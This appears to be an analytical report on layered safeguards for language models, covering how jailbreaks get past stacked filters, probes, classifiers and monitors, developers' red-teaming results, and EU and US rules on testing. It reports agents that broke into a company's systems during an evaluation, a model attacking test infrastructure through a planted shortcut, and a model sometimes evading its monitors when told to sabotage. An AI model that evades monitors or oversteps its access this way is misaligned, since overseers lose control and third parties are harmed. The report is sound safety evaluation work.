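Safeguards' failures are correlated mainly because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever the safeguard. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often unprotected Vicuna answered each request, the average correlation (phi) fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. In a statistical model of the same data, the difficulty of the request accounted for 83% of the correlation. On Llama-2, which resists far more attacks, difficulty accounted for only 34%, and the results of repeated attacks on the unprotected model varied too much to serve as a baseline.

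The product rule still fails, because shared difficulty is enough to make layers miss the same cases, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of separately written programs. Shared difficulty also limits how much a developer can learn from comparing pairs of layers. A phi of 0.5 or 0.6 may reflect the test requests more than the two layers.

*Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the project, reported correlations between 0.30 and 0.75 for all 15 pairs that could be measured, and suggested that safeguards fail together because they all protect the same model. But the experiments didn't repeat the attack with different random starting points, so they couldn't show how much correlation the attack produced by itself. The later results are compatible with a shared cause in the model but can be explained without one.

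### Whether two layers fail on the same prompt

In a deployed stack, every layer faces the same attack prompt. To reproduce this, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 800 prompts from their attacks through each safeguard. On Vicuna, the likelihood filter and the early probe blocked none of the prompts. Both passed on the model's own answers, which gave them a phi of 1, the value that normally means two layers have exactly the same weaknesses. The anomaly filter and the middle probe also left at least 770 answers unchanged, so for these four safeguards, phi mostly measured their failure to intervene.

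Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend also running the unprotected model on the same prompts. On Llama-2, this comparison also showed that a high block rate can be misleading. The middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts but provided almost no protection, because nearly all of those 514 would have failed anyway. The anomaly filter blocked only 295, but many of those would have succeeded.

### What gets past the assembled stack

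The table below gives the share of harmful requests for which the attack succeeded on Vicuna. The product column multiplies the published results for the separate layers. The next column counts requests that got past every layer when each was tested separately, so it accounts for overlap between the layers' failures.

| Stack | Product rule | Past every layer in separate tests | Assembled stack | Best single layer |
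|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood and anomaly filters | 53% | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Two probes | 55% | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle probe and priming prompt | 55% | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Anomaly filter and aggregator | 48% | 59% | 66% | 65% |
| Six layers without the guard model | 14% | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| All seven layers | 0.4% | 2% | 2% | 3% |

The product rule is especially inaccurate for the six-layer stack, predicting 14% when the true figure was 57%. This is partly because each separate test included the model itself, which resisted 26% of attacks with no safeguards. Multiplying the six results counts that resistance six times. A developer can make the same mistake with any end-to-end test that counts the model's own refusals as successes for the filter.

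Even the estimate that allows for overlap was too low by a statistically significant margin for the six-layer stack and each of the four pairs. None of the pairs did better than its stronger member. The six-layer stack outperformed its strongest layer by about 7 percentage points, compared with the improvement of about 17 points predicted from the separate tests.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between layers and to an attacker who adapts to the whole stack. Their own figures suggest that chance could explain much of the gap for the pairs. An attack may fail on a request in one run and succeed in the next. On unprotected Vicuna, the attack succeeded 74% of the time, and the phi between two runs was 0.62, so both runs would succeed on about 67% of requests:

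0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67

A developer who tested two layers that did nothing separately would therefore predict a joint miss rate of 67%, but the true rate was 74%. That 7-point gap is close to the gaps of 7 to 9 points for the four pairs. Whatever the cause, relying on separate tests would lead a developer to underestimate the joint miss rate.

The pattern was similar on Llama-2. The six-layer stack let through 6.3% of attacks, although the predicted rate was 1.3% and its best single layer let through only 5.3%. None of 300 attempts got past all seven layers. Alotaibi and Ahmed report that they found no successful attack within their search limits, which does not show that none exists.

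### The cost in false refusals

Alotaibi and Ahmed also gave the safeguards 100 harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones. Unprotected Vicuna refused 8 of them. The system refused 26 with only the guard model, 26 with only the middle probe and 39 with only the priming prompt. The predicted rate of 0.60 mentioned earlier is the share of prompts that at least one safeguard caused the system to refuse. The assembled stack refused 23 more, for a measured rate of 0.83.

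The system had answered the extra 23 prompts when each safeguard was used alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute them to interactions involving the priming prompt and the aggregator, which change how the model answers. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts, the combined results of the individual tests predicted a false refusal rate of 90%, but the assembled stack refused 398 prompts (99.5%).

Combining layers can also disable one of them. In *The Price of Safety* (2026), a study of defences for AI agents' memory, researchers wrapped four defences around one another, which left one unable to reach the memory, so it failed on every question. They fixed this before the reported runs, but they noticed it only because the program crashed, and a silent failure could have looked like a valid result.

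For Vicuna, the guard model alone let through 3% of attacks and refused 26% of harmless prompts. Adding the other six layers changed these figures to 2% and 83%. The improvement in security was too small to distinguish from chance. Based on the results for this attack alone, a developer should keep only the guard model.

### When the attack changes

A second kind of attack makes that advice look much worse. Alotaibi and Ahmed used it against each safeguard separately, with these success rates on Vicuna:

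| Safeguard | First kind of attack | Second kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Priming prompt | 75% | 7% |
| Aggregator | 65% | 19% |
| Each of the other four | 72% to 75% | 21% to 24% |

The second attack tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts per request, which probably explains why it usually succeeded less often. But fewer prompts can't explain why the guard model's miss rate rose from 3% to 19%, close to the 22% with no safeguard. A developer that multiplied the guard model's 3% by the other layers' miss rates would underestimate the stack's miss rate against the second attack by at least a factor of six, even if those rates were all correct. Leave-one-out testing with only the first attack would have identified the guard model as the layer that mattered and the priming prompt as nearly worthless.

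The same results are the study's best argument for layering. If two layers can only block, together they miss no more of each type of attack than the better layer misses alone. If the guard model and the priming prompt each worked as well in combination as they do alone, the pair would let through at most 3% of the first kind of attack and 7% of the second. An attacker who could choose either kind would succeed at most 7% of the time, compared with 19% against the guard model alone and 75% against the priming prompt alone.

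In what Littlewood and Strigini call tailored diversity, each layer is especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others. This doesn't require the layers to fail independently, but it gives little reason to test any of them less, because each would be the main protection against one kind of attack.

The 7% is also an optimistic estimate. The priming prompt changes the model's answers instead of blocking them, so the limit isn't guaranteed to hold. Alotaibi and Ahmed didn't attack this combination, and an attacker might find a third approach that works against both layers. The two layers would also refuse many harmless prompts, since the priming prompt alone made the model refuse 39% of them.

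### How far the results apply

Vicuna and Llama-2 are much smaller and older than the models that leading companies now protect, and the attacks were single prompts, not long conversations. Several of the safeguards were also weak. Layering might help a stack of well-trained classifiers more than it helps a stack in which four of seven layers do almost nothing.

The method is least informative about strong safeguards, because they produce too few failures to compare. Results from repeated attacks on Llama-2 varied so much that two runs appeared to confirm the finding from Vicuna and a third contradicted it. Developers have the same difficulty with the layers they most want to claim credit for.

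The grading adds some uncertainty. When the automated grader judged the same answer twice, its verdicts differed 4.7% of the time. One of the researchers also judged 618 answers, most of them difficult cases, and counted 494 as successful attacks, whereas the automated graders had counted 402. The true success rates may therefore be somewhat higher than published. Errors of this size couldn't produce the difference between 3% and 74%, but they could affect the smaller differences between the weak safeguards. Even with the human labels, no pair of those weaker safeguards was above the baseline from repeated attacks.

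Few comparable studies exist to check these results against. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) describes itself as the first systematic study of how defences combine within and across the stages of a pipeline.

Tests on commercial systems show that safeguards can make attacks much slower. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the institute's testers found a way past every system, but that the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. The announcement doesn't say how much of the increase came from adding layers rather than improving them.

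A developer could credit layering by attacker effort instead of miss rates, as in Clymer and colleagues' safety case. Suppose one blocking layer takes skilled testers five hours to defeat and another takes eight. The two together should take at least eight hours, because any attack that gets past both also gets past the harder one. To claim thirteen hours, the developer has to show that defeating one layer doesn't help with the other. To claim anything like the product of the two numbers, the developer would need evidence that attackers can't work on the layers one at a time.

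## What developers test, and at which level

Anthropic and OpenAI test many of their safeguard layers individually and also have people attack the assembled stack. These tests differ in difficulty because the developers mostly test single layers on fixed sets of prompts that a program grades, while human attackers who adapt mostly target several layers at once. The published rates often come from different test sets, so readers can't simply multiply them to find how often every layer misses the same case.

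### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic trains language models to recognize requests and answers that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It calls these models constitutional classifiers because their training examples come from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) put one classifier on the input and one on the output. They cite the Swiss cheese model to justify using both, and trained the input classifier partly to catch attempts to get around the output classifier.

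One group of developers first had people attack its whole safeguard stack. Through the bug bounty company HackerOne, it invited 405 participants and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten dangerous questions. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the attacks (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). No reported jailbreak got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

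That is about 12 hours per invited person, though those who took part may have spent much longer. The attackers in Clymer and colleagues' safety case keep trying for more than two weeks.

One report seemed to succeed because Anthropic had made an error in deploying the output classifier. The classifier itself had flagged the answer, so a test of the classifier alone would have counted the case as a catch, and only a test of the assembled system could have found the error.

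The prototype in that test refused too many harmless requests to be a practical product. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more usable pair of classifiers and tested them automatically. With the classifiers on, the system refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts that had been kept out of training. With them off, the model alone refused 14%. The classifiers therefore stopped at least 94% of the attempts that the model would have answered:

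1 − 0.05/0.86 ≈ 0.94

The model's own training provided little backup in that test, which gave little reason to test the classifiers less. The new pair of classifiers raised refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%. The 4,720 hours of human testing were spent on different classifiers, so these figures don't describe one system that was both thoroughly attacked and practical to run.

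Cunningham and colleagues later had people attack four complete systems. They counted a vulnerability as high-risk if one attack got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Added computation (first system = 100) | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
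| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The last system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability, found in 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. If the last system were only as good as the first, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The true uncertainty is larger, because this calculation treats attempts as independent. Testers made about 114 attempts an hour, so many were probably automated or very similar to one another.

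Bounty results also depend on who takes part. In the bounty test of the third system, no participant found a single jailbreak that made it answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model. Expert testers outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the same system, but only with substantial effort.

### What a cheap first stage saves

The third and fourth systems are cascades. In the third, the small classifier costs about a third as much to run as the larger one and passes on about 10% of traffic. If running the larger classifier on everything costs 1, the cascade costs:

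0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The first stage uses about 77% of that compute, so making it more efficient saves the most. The fourth system replaces it with a probe. In Cunningham and colleagues' example with open models, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations for each token (a word or part of a word), while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe adds almost no compute, so running the second stage on 5.5% of traffic brings the total to about 0.055, an eighth of 0.43.

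This saving lets Anthropic keep a strong second stage, but it makes the probe's misses matter more. About 94.5% of production traffic never reaches the separate classifier, so only the probe and the model's own training can stop a harmful exchange in that traffic.

In the third system, Anthropic set the two stages by different standards. The small classifier, which mainly controls missed attacks, had to flag the vast majority of known attacks. The larger classifier, which mainly controls false alarms, could flag no more than 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, when run alone.

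Cunningham and colleagues also tested the probe and the separate classifiers individually, on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human red teaming. The probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, doing better than the small classifier from the third system and almost as well as the larger one. Averaging the probe's score with the larger classifier's gave the best result, clearly better than either alone.

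They looked for the reason by measuring how the scores correlated. The probe and the larger classifier ranked the attacks less similarly than the two classifiers did, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data. This is some of the best evidence from a developer that two of its layers complement each other, but it isn't enough to support a claim for credit. The correlation covers all the attacks, not just the ones a layer misses, and two layers can rank most attacks differently while missing the same few. The attacks were also recorded in advance, so nobody had adapted them to the combination.

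### OpenAI's two-stage monitors

OpenAI's July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse and use tools, bases its case for the biological safeguards on three claims. The first is that users can't cause severe harm by the routes in OpenAI's threat model. The second is that if a harmful answer gets through, OpenAI can detect the user and respond in time. The third is that thieves are unlikely to obtain a version of the model without safeguards. Tests of the model, its monitors and the assembled stack support the first claim, and a test of account enforcement supports the second.

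The monitors form a cascade like GPT-5.6's, with a reasoning monitor behind a topic classifier that looks only for biology. OpenAI published a catch rate for each:

| Stage | What it has to recognize | Catch rate | Share of its flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology, in traffic resembling production | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous content, in difficult biology cases | 83.8% | 64.7% |

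If both rates applied to the same harmful cases, and the second were the rate on cases that the first stage passes on, the cascade would catch:

0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.804

Together, the two stages would catch about 80.4% of harmful cases and miss about 19.6%. If the reasoning monitor's 83.8% catch rate applies to all harmful cases, rather than only those the topic classifier flags, the combined rate could be anywhere from 79.8% to 83.8%, depending on how the stages' misses overlap. On these figures, OpenAI had much more to gain from improving the reasoning monitor, because a perfect monitor would raise the combined rate from 80.4% to 96%, while a perfect topic classifier would raise it only to 83.8%.

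The choice of test cases matters more than the overlap. The topic classifier's 96% catch rate is for biology of all kinds, most of it presumably harmless, and a program labeled its test cases. Biology experts labeled the reasoning monitor's test cases, and those cases included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. The real catch rate for ordinary harmful requests may be well above 80%, but requests written to hide their topic could get past the first stage more than 4% of the time.

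OpenAI tested the model's training separately. Alone, the model gave a safe response to 87.9% of prompts from red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, and to 96.9% of difficult prompts resembling production traffic. OpenAI describes the remainder as cases in which the other safeguards are needed. For the first set, the remainder is 12.1%. The share that would also get past the monitors, if they missed 19.6% of these prompts too, depends heavily on the overlap:

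| Relationship between the model's misses and the monitors' | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| Independent | 2.4% |
| A correlation (phi) of 0.43, as between Yang's two judges | 7.9% |
| The monitors miss everything the model misses | 12.1% |

OpenAI didn't publish this calculation. It could replace the three possibilities with one measured rate just by running the monitors on the model's unsafe answers to those prompts.

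The card also includes a small test of account bans, in which OpenAI sent two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement process. Every active tester reached the queue for human review, and staff banned the testers' accounts. The process evidently works on people who attack intensively, but the test didn't measure how soon it would catch someone who asks a few careful questions a week.

Another test measured how much help a novice could get with the full stack in place. Contractors with scientific backgrounds outside biology took two quizzes about dangerous biological agents, one with ChatGPT agent and one with only search engines and other ordinary resources. On one subject, average scores were 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. On the other, they were 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without it. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, so it could have missed a smaller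 but still worrying one.

### Reusing a layer's test results

For GPT-5, which came out a month later, OpenAI used the same monitors and republished the same catch rates without retesting. The justification for this reduction in testing is that the monitors hadn't changed, not that other layers would catch what the monitors missed. But the model had changed, so the monitors would be checking somewhat different answers.

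OpenAI used red teaming to partially check its safeguards. Nineteen testers with doctorates in biology spent about 380 hours attacking GPT-5 and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. Three of the reports contained information specific enough to be useful to an attacker, and OpenAI found that its monitor would have blocked all three.

A larger campaign on a platform run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, produced 277 successful reports from 28,367 attempts. OpenAI sorted the reports into six types and checked ten of each against the monitor, which would have blocked 58 of the 60. The other two were grading mistakes, so the monitor missed none of the 58 valid cases.

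This is the right kind of evidence for credit, because it measures how well one layer handles the cases that another layer misses. If the 58 were random draws, OpenAI could be 95% confident that the monitor misses less than about 5% of such cases. But they came from only six types of attack. OpenAI also says the monitor "would have" blocked them, which suggests that it wasn't blocking these answers when the testers obtained them, so the testers may have had no reason to look for attacks that beat both layers.

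### What outside testers found at each layer

Outside organizations looked for attacks that beat every layer and reported which layers held. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT agent and found three weaknesses that let attacks past some layers but not all. It warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent while it reasons and uses tools, which could be a single point of failure. If FAR.AI was right, the monitor needed to be tested almost as thoroughly as if it were the only safeguard, regardless of how many other layers OpenAI had.

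In 80 hours of testing GPT-5, FAR.AI again found partial weaknesses and one possible way past the monitoring system, though using it badly degraded the answers. It found no attack that got high-quality answers past every layer.

The UK AI Security Institute had more success, probably because OpenAI gave it more information, including the written content policy and the monitors' reasoning. Over four rounds of testing and repair before the release of ChatGPT agent, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the product, and OpenAI patched all seven. On GPT-5, the institute found several jailbreaks that bypassed the model's training without making its answers worse. The monitor flagged the resulting content for all but one of them, which got past every layer. OpenAI said it was patching that jailbreak, and that anyone developing it in practice would have triggered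 numerous flags and eventually a ban.

These results favor layering, because most attacks that beat the model didn't beat the monitor, but a determined attacker needs only the exception.

### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI released Astra, its first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its own framework. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now reports the combined performance of the two-stage monitor instead of a rate for each stage, so readers no longer need to multiply rates from different test sets.

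OpenAI still tests the model's own training separately from the rest of the stack. Astra gave a safe response to 99.8% of severe biology prompts and wrongly refused 2.2% of benign ones. *Path to Astra* reports that the model refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested the model alone against automated attackers that adapted over several turns, and counted a success only if the model withstood every attempt. This test is much closer to a real attack than a fixed set of prompts is.

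Four private companies then tried to jailbreak the model with its safeguards on. OpenAI showed them which stages of the stack had blocked a request, so they could work on one layer at a time. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated red teaming did find new jailbreaks, and the company added protections against them. Part of that search used the equivalent of an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on one A100, an Nvidia AI chip. The card doesn't report how many hours the four companies spent, so readers can't compare their effort with the 1,736 hours that testers spent on Anthropic's system.

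SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, got a less favorable result. A safeguarded configuration of Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of benign requests.

The safeguarded system scored below the 99.8% for the model's training alone, but the gap must come mainly from differences between the tests. Adding layers that only block can't lower the score on the same cases with the same grading. SecureBio chose its own requests and counted refusals, while OpenAI used its own prompts and counted safe responses, which can include harmless general answers. A developer that took 99.8% as the model's catch rate on SecureBio's requests would badly overestimate its stack.

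The Astra card also reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in OpenAI's own tests. On 1,810 attacks selected by Gray Swan, with safeguards enabled, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%. That would be about 0.6% per attempt if every attempt were equally likely to succeed, so much of the difference between the two results comes from counting repeated attempts.

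### Tests with layers switched off

SecureBio measured Astra's biological capabilities with the model's production classifiers off, because a blocked answer would not show what the model knows. OpenAI does the same when it tests how agents behave.

In one such test, OpenAI gave agents very hard hacking exercises and planted a shortcut that required attacking the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the infrastructure in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test after agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's later testing suggested that the production safeguards of the time would have prevented the break-in, which implies that the evaluation lacked at least some of them.

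The Astra card contains one real comparison with and without a safeguard. OpenAI gives agents a confirmation policy, which tells them when to get the user's approval before acting. It ran deliberately difficult workplace tasks both ways and counted harmful outcomes, such as unauthorized purchases or leaked data:

| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
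| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy prevented more than half of the harmful outcomes for Sol but only about an eighth for Astra. OpenAI would have greatly overestimated the policy's protection for Astra if it had relied on Sol's results.

Astra also has a new monitor that watches for agents acting outside their instructions. It checks an agent's reasoning and actions while the agent keeps working, so harm can occur before it intervenes. What the monitor can do depends on how customers connect to the model. For some requests it can raise an alert but can't automatically pause the conversation, and one interface doesn't have it at all, because agents there can't reason and use tools at the same time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in the company's adversarial tests, Astra could sometimes evade its internal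 monitors when instructed to carry out sabotage, but the paper gives no catch rate for the new monitor.

### Google DeepMind

Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Google DeepMind combines automated safety evaluations with manual red teaming by specialist teams. The company's documentation for Gemini separates content safety from advanced capabilities. Google DeepMind's testing is harder to compare because Kumari gives no tester hours or miss rates for individual layers.

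Kramár and colleagues at the company justify cascades by citing earlier experiments in which a probe backed by a language model achieved most of the language model's performance with little more compute than the probe alone. This is a good reason to build a cascade, but it doesn't establish how thoroughly to test the probe.

### The developers compared

| Developer and layer | Tested alone | Tested with other layers | Outside testers | Published result |
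|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the model's training (2025) | Yes, with classifiers off | Yes | HackerOne participants | Refused 14% of jailbreak attempts alone |
| Anthropic, probe (2026) | Yes, on recorded attacks | Yes | Participants in a bounty program | Let through about 1.4% of attacks alone |
| Anthropic, probe and classifier together (2026) | Yes, on recorded attacks | Yes, for 1,736 hours | Participants in a bounty program | 1 high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts |
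| OpenAI, topic classifier (2025) | Yes | Yes | FAR.AI, UK and US government institutes | Caught 96.0% of biology content |
| OpenAI, reasoning monitor (2025) | Yes | Yes | The same | Caught 83.8% of difficult cases |
| OpenAI, account bans (2025) | Yes, for two days | Not as a separate result | None named | Staff banned every active tester |
| OpenAI, the model's training (Astra, 2026) | Yes | Yes | SecureBio and four private companies | 99.8% safe on severe biology prompts |
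| Google DeepMind, Gemini | Automated evaluations | Manual red teaming, level not stated | None named by Kumari | No rate given by Kumari |

### Whether anyone states a rule for credit

None of these documents gives a rule for how much a developer may lower one layer's requirement because another layer exists. In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI required the topic classifier to catch at least 95% of biology content, but it didn't derive that figure from the reasoning monitor's performance or from a target for the whole stack. OpenAI's public account of Astra's safeguards summarizes a longer internal report, so the company may have a rule it hasn't published.

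OpenAI does informally take other layers into account when it judges one layer. For one test, it collected 22 software components similar to those that help contain its agents, and Astra found a way through 10 of them. OpenAI wrote that the security of these components is "not load bearing", because stronger barriers such as hardened virtual machines stand behind them. This reasoning fits the view that layers share the burden, though the card doesn't say how many failures would be too many. In a post from August 2026, OpenAI said it was investing in automated tests that would continuously attack the boundaries of its research environment, so it apparently doesn't treat the extra barriers as a reason to test less often.

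OpenAI is stricter about the model itself. It runs its main safety evaluations without the surrounding safeguards to make sure that the model's own behavior is good enough. It also says that its monitors for unauthorized actions "cannot replace good alignment of our models". OpenAI therefore comes close to the view that each layer must be tested as if it stood alone, at least for the layer it considers most important.

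For biology, OpenAI is less concerned about a single answer getting past one layer, because it hypothesizes that an attacker needs repeated help. That reasoning wouldn't apply to a cyberattack in which a single answer provides a working exploit.

Access programs remove some protections for users whom a developer trusts. With Daybreak Blue, a program for vetted security professionals, Astra completed 92% of proof-of-concept exploit tasks, compared with 2.4% without it. OpenAI still monitors these users, but vetting and account security now have to stop many misuses that the other layers would have blocked. The card describes how OpenAI verifies users but includes no estimate of how often an attacker could pass the checks or take over a trusted account.

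## What laws, codes and official guidance require

Neither the developers' safety reports nor the main laws and official guidelines in Europe and the United States specify how much one safeguard layer may reduce the testing that another needs. The laws and guidelines require developers to test a model, make a whole system robust, or follow a plan they wrote themselves. The European Union's code of practice comes closest to such a rule, because it links how deeply a developer must test its safeguards to how much the developer relies on them.

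### The EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the robustness of these systems "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", including backup or fail-safe plans. The article doesn't specify how far redundancy may count toward robustness, or whether a company has to show that the redundant parts fail independently. The robustness requirement applies to the system as a whole.

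That sentence is in the paragraph on errors, faults and inconsistencies. The next paragraph, on outsiders exploiting a system's vulnerabilities, calls for measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks but doesn't mention redundancy. So Article 15 gives more support to a backup against breakdowns than to a second classifier against jailbreaks. The preamble also supports this reading. Its example, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75*, is a mechanism that safely stops a system when something abnormal happens, which resembles a chemical plant's shutdown function more than a second filter.

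An amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

For a general-purpose chatbot, Article 55 usually matters more. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. Their developers must carry out and document "adversarial testing of the model" (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*) and assess and mitigate systemic risks (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*). Neither requirement mentions individual safeguards.

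A developer can show that it complies by following an approved code of practice or by meeting a European harmonised standard, which creates a presumption of compliance for whatever the standard covers. If it does neither, *Article 55* requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. A standard that didn't cover layered safeguards would leave the question of credit unchanged.

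The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### The EU's code of practice

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance with the AI Act. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects the most advanced developers to test their models. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the chapter's duties.

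The key passage, Appendix 3.3, requires developers to test their safety mitigations (the code's term for safeguards) at a breadth and depth that fits the "extent to which systemic risk acceptance determination depends on the effectiveness of specific mitigations". This means that the more a developer's decision to release a model depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard, including against jailbreaks.

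Supporters of all three views on credit could cite this passage. A developer that wants credit could argue that its release decision depends less on each layer because other layers may catch what it misses. A supporter of standalone testing could answer that if nobody knows how the layers' misses overlap, the decision may depend entirely on one layer. A developer that bases its decision on an end-to-end test could argue that the decision depends on the stack, so it must test the stack as a whole. The code doesn't specify which reading is correct, and it contains no miss rate, no limit on credit and no requirement to show that safeguards fail independently.

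It does require safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and developers must add a safety margin to their risk assessment in case attackers get around a safeguard or someone switches it off. They must also consider how likely a safeguard's effectiveness is to change. A developer that only multiplied two miss rates from a fixed set of prompts would have trouble meeting these conditions.

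The code addresses overlap between safeguards only indirectly, in two places. It requires developers to describe the limitations of every safety mitigation, and its example is training that makes a model's future bad behavior harder to spot, so that one safeguard weakens another. The glossary also suggests repeating evaluations with stronger or weaker mitigations as one way to show that results are accurate. Leave-one-out testing would fit this, although the code doesn't require it.

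The code by Samwald and colleagues also requires independent evaluators to test the model before release, unless it is similar to or safer than one that has already been through the process, or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and can't find any. After release, the developer must give some evaluators free access to two versions of the model, the most capable one on the market and the one with the fewest safety mitigations. Evaluators can compare the two to measure the combined effect of the safeguards. They would need versions in between to measure what each layer contributes, and the code doesn't guarantee access to those.

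The code doesn't require developers to repeat assessments that are still appropriate, so they can reuse a classifier's test results if nothing relevant has changed. But they must update their report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, if they have good reason to think their case for accepting the risk no longer holds. For their most capable models, they must generally update it at least every six months.

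### American guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers safeguards in a draft guideline, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). The guideline is voluntary, and NIST acknowledges that the recommended practices may not suit every situation.

NIST recommends testing "the model without safeguards, the model with safeguards", and the model inside a finished product. This is more explicit than the EU code about testing at several levels. But the second of these tests covers the safeguards as a group, so a developer could follow the recommendation without testing any classifier by itself.

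Under the NIST guideline, developers estimate the "residual risk" that remains with all safeguards in place. They may also take into account barriers outside the company, such as how hard it is to obtain dangerous materials. Before relying on any safeguard, they should have evidence that it works. If they add one because testing revealed a risk, NIST suggests that they consider another round of red teaming with it switched on. This is close to the view that developers should test the assembled stack, since the new safeguard is judged by its effect on the whole system.

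NIST also recommends detecting misuse with a cascade, in which inexpensive automated scans come first and people check what the scans flag. It advises developers to test these systems periodically, but doesn't say how many cases the first stage may miss. This omission matters because nobody reviews the cases that the first stage doesn't flag.

Like the EU code, the guideline calls for a margin of safety, and suggests a larger one where harm would be more severe or the estimate is less certain. A developer that multiplies the layers' miss rates without measuring how much their misses overlap has a very uncertain estimate, so by this advice it should claim less credit for its safeguards.

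The *International AI Safety Report*, a government-backed expert review, also favors combining safeguards. It estimates that skilled attackers get through about half the time when given ten attempts. This is a reason not to assume that layers are enough, but a regulator can't tell from the estimate how much protection each layer adds.

### State laws and the White House accord

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws as versions of one template, with Illinois's SB 315 closely following California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. In Illinois, the framework must cover risk assessment, mitigations, cybersecurity, internal governance and third-party evaluations, among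 other subjects, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

The template leaves most of the content to the developer, so one developer could promise to test every layer against a fixed target and another could promise only end-to-end tests. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the Illinois law encourages but doesn't require developers to match or exceed industry best practice in what they disclose.

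Illinois goes further than the other two states in checking whether developers keep their promises. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls SB 315 the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Annual audits start on January 1, 2028, according to Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

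The auditor mainly checks whether a developer follows its own framework. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* adds that the auditor must evaluate whether internal controls are working and whether there are material gaps. "Internal controls" could be read to include technical safeguards. But DLA Piper (2026) points out that the law doesn't define the term and that its only example concerns the senior staff responsible for carrying out the framework, so an auditor could reasonably conclude that the law is about management.

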